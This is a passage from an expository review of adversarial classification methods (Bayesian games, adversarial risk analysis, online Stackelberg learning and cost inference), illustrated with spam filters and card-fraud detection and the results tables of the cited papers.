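In the example, the defender picks one fixed threshold. Bayesian games extend the idea by letting both sides choose strategies while the defender has a prior over the attacker's payoffs. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) applies this to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label, and gives conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) studies the same class of games.

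For classification, Roussillon and Loiseau's *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* builds on the game of Dritsoula and colleagues. An attacker of type i who sends input v gains Uᵢ(v) if it passes and loses Lᵢ(v) if the defender flags it. Both amounts can depend on the input, so they can include the cost of producing it. The defender picks a limit Gᵢ on what each type can earn on average, then flags v just often enough to enforce every limit. For type i alone, the required probability is

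(Uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (Uᵢ(v) + Lᵢ(v)),

or zero if this is negative. With several types, the defender uses the highest of these probabilities. Lower limits reduce the damage from attacks but cause more false alarms, and a linear program finds the best balance. The defender has one number to choose per type, however many features the detector uses.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. A fraudster gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing if it doesn't, so the formula becomes 1 − G/amount. When blocking a genuine payment cost the bank 0.6% of its value, the bank flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time, which limits fraudsters to an average gain of about €70 per attempt. When blocking one cost 7.4%, the bank flagged €700 payments only about 10% of the time. The example has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't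 test how well a prior works.

The longer version of the paper simulates a game with two types of attacker, which want opposite kinds of input. When the types were equally common, the first could use more profitable attacks than when it was alone, because the defender had less reason to concentrate on it. When the first type made up 95% of attackers, it lost most of that advantage, and the second type moved to more profitable attacks. Being rare protects an attacker here for the same reason as in the two-cost example.

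In another simulation, with four types, random payoffs and more than 500,000 possible inputs, 100 training examples were enough to train a near-optimal detector. The defender could learn from the labelled data how common each type was and how honest users behaved, but it had to know every type's payoffs in advance, which is harder for most defenders.

### Simulating the attacker's decision

A Bayesian game usually assumes common knowledge. In Roussillon and Loiseau's basic model, both sides know the payoffs of every type, the proportion of each and the behaviour of honest users, and only the attacker's type is private. Real spammers and email providers don't have this common knowledge. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption in *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*. Their defender uses its own beliefs about the attacker to forecast what the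 attacker will do, instead of looking for an equilibrium.

To forecast what a spammer would do with a given message, the defender draws a gain, a cost and an estimate of the chance of being caught from probability distributions that represent its beliefs. It then works out the spammer's best edit for those values. In the experiments, the defender repeats this 1,000 times. If 300 of the draws lead to the same edit, the defender gives that edit a probability of 30%.

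When a message arrives, the defender lists the original spam messages it could have come from. It multiplies the probability of each original by the probability of the edit and adds the products. It then compares the total with the probability that an honest sender wrote the message, allowing for the costs of the two kinds of error. Dalvi and colleagues' adapted filter is the special case in which every edit has a probability of 0 or 1.

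Naveiro and colleagues tested this on three email collections with a simulated spammer who could add up to two words.

| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | False positives | Missed spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Spambase | Simulated attacker | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Enron | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Enron | Simulated attacker | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
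| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | Simulated attacker | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

The fall in false positives is surprising, since honest senders changed nothing. Naveiro and colleagues explain that their simulated spammer hardly ever sends a message unedited, so a message that looks like unedited spam is probably genuine. This reasoning helps only if the spammer behaves as forecast. For the same reason, a spammer who edits nothing might get past the detector.

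In the main experiment, which allowed one added word, the defender's beliefs were centred on the spammer's true payoffs. For example, adding a word cost the spammer 0.5, and the defender believed the cost was between 0.4 and 0.6. Naveiro and colleagues then varied the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. When this estimate was close to what the defender expected, a version with fixed beliefs did about as well as the one with uncertain beliefs, and assuming too much uncertainty reduced accuracy. When the estimate was further off, the version with uncertain beliefs did better, and its accuracy never fell below 87%. They didn't test a defender who was wrong about the gain or the cost of an edit, so the experiment supports the method only when the defender's mistake is about the spammer's knowledge.

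The method is slow because the number of possible originals grows rapidly with the number of words a spammer can change. Considering a random half of the possible originals roughly halved the typical computing time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%. With a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 84.1%.

### Learning from responses after deployment

A defender who can frequently update the detector may not need to specify attackers' costs beforehand. In the model of Dong and colleagues, the defender deploys a linear detector, receives one input, learns whether it was spam and updates the detector. Each spammer may have a different cost function, which the defender never sees.

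Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, which is the defender's total loss minus the loss the best fixed detector would have had on the messages spammers would have sent in response to it. For example, suppose spammers write "money" because the filter flags "cash". A filter that flagged "money" instead would have been perfect on the messages that arrived, but spammers would have responded to it by writing "cash".

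The algorithm never estimates costs, but tries slightly different detectors and moves towards those with lower losses. Senders of genuine email don't react to the detector, so the defender can calculate how any other detector would have scored their messages. Spammers do react, so the defender learns only the loss under the detector it used. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the share of spam is higher. Under the standard bounds, halving the average regret takes about four times as many rounds if no senders react and sixteen times as many if they all do.

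The guarantee requires a cost that more than doubles when the change doubles, such as a squared distance, and a benefit that rises steadily with the score. It also covers only the average over many rounds, so some of the detectors may be poor. The defender also has to find out which delivered messages were spam. In card fraud, finding out which approved payments were fraudulent may take weeks.

Roussillon and Loiseau also give an online version of their game, in which the defender knows each type's payoffs but not how common the types are. In simulations, the defender came close to the best strategy after about 10,000 inputs, of which about 1,000 came from attackers. At the fraud rate in their card data, 10,000 payments would include only about 17 frauds.

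### What observed changes reveal

The defender can also estimate the costs from how attackers respond to different detectors, and then design a detector for those costs. Suppose each spammer has a cost of ½cd² for changing the number of links by d, and gains 1 for every point it takes off the detector's score. If each link adds w points to the score, the spammer's best response is to remove w/c links. The defender sees an average of 8 links per spam message when w is 1, and 6 when w is 2. If x is the average number the spammers would prefer to send, then x − 1/c = 8 and x − 2/c = 6, so c is 0.5 and x is 10. The defender could not have found c and x from one detector alone, because an average of 8 links could result from a small change from 9 or a large one from 20.

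According to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (2023), by Lin and Zrnic, takes this kind of approach. The learner first explores according to a plan fixed in advance, then uses the responses to choose a model from a class that may not contain the true one. A fitted model can predict responses to detectors the defender has never deployed, which Dong and colleagues' method can't do. But those predictions may be badly wrong if the model's form is wrong.

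The calculation also gives wrong estimates if spammers respond slowly. Suppose that when the defender measures the second average, spammers have removed only a quarter of the extra links they will eventually remove, so the average is 7.5. The defender then concludes that c is 2 and x is 8.5. It raises the weight to 4, expecting spam to average 6.5 links, but the average eventually falls to 2. The defender has relied more heavily on a feature that is four times as easy to change as the defender believed.

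An attacker who understands the test can do this deliberately. If spammers keep sending 8 links when the weight rises to 2, the number of links appears impossible to change. Holding back means losing some deliveries, so it is worthwhile only if the attacker is patient and large enough to influence the estimate. A group that sends much of the spam might do it, but one small spammer among thousands has no reason to. Most of the work described here assumes that each attacker responds to the current detector without thinking about the next one. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) cites research by Haghtalab and colleagues (2022) on agents who look ahead.

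Even prompt and honest responses can be ambiguous. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) points out that a learner who doesn't know the costs may be unable to tell whether a mistake comes from a bad classifier or a bad cost estimate. If spam slips just under the threshold, the threshold may be too lenient, or the edits may cost the spammer less than the defender thought. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) lets each person have a different, unknown ability to change features, so the learner can't compute an equilibrium in advance and has to rely on repeated interaction.

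Keeping the detector secret also makes attackers' costs harder to infer. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who respond to their own estimate of a hidden classifier. In that setting, an edit may fail because the attacker guessed wrong about the detector, and a defender who attributes the failure to high costs would be mistaken.

### Choosing an approach

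If only attackers adapt, a defender can start by training several detectors, each with a different lower limit on the attackers' costs, and comparing their false positives. If the strictest detector flags hardly any more honest inputs than the others, worst-case training is the obvious choice, and the defender doesn't need a prior or an experiment. Worst-case training is also the safest option for a defender who can deploy only once or can't accept a bad first round.

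In the two-cost example, compared with training on a 10% prior, worst-case training raises average error by 9.0 percentage points if the true cost is $6 and lowers it by 6.4 points if the true cost is $2. It therefore gives lower average error overall only if the probability of the $2 cost is above about 59%. This break-even probability would be lower if a missed attack did more harm than a false positive. A defender with good records of who attacks and what they gain can use a Bayesian game. A defender with only rough beliefs about attackers can use adversarial risk analysis if there are few enough possible edits to simulate. With either method, the defender should check how many attacks would get through if the rare type of attacker became common.

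Learning from responses suits a defender who can update often, gets labels quickly and faces many small attackers. It is less suitable when a few large groups send most of the attacks. It can also perform poorly when costs drift, because low regret means only that the defender did nearly as well as the best fixed detector, and perhaps no fixed detector stays good for long.

A defender can combine these approaches by starting with a cautious range of costs and revising it as attackers respond. If attackers keep making a change and profiting from it, the change costs less than they gain, and the defender can lower its estimate at once. If they don't make a change, it may be expensive, or they may be slow, unaware of it or holding back. The defender should therefore raise the lower limit of its range only after a long wait, or when separate evidence such as a market price supports the higher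 figure.
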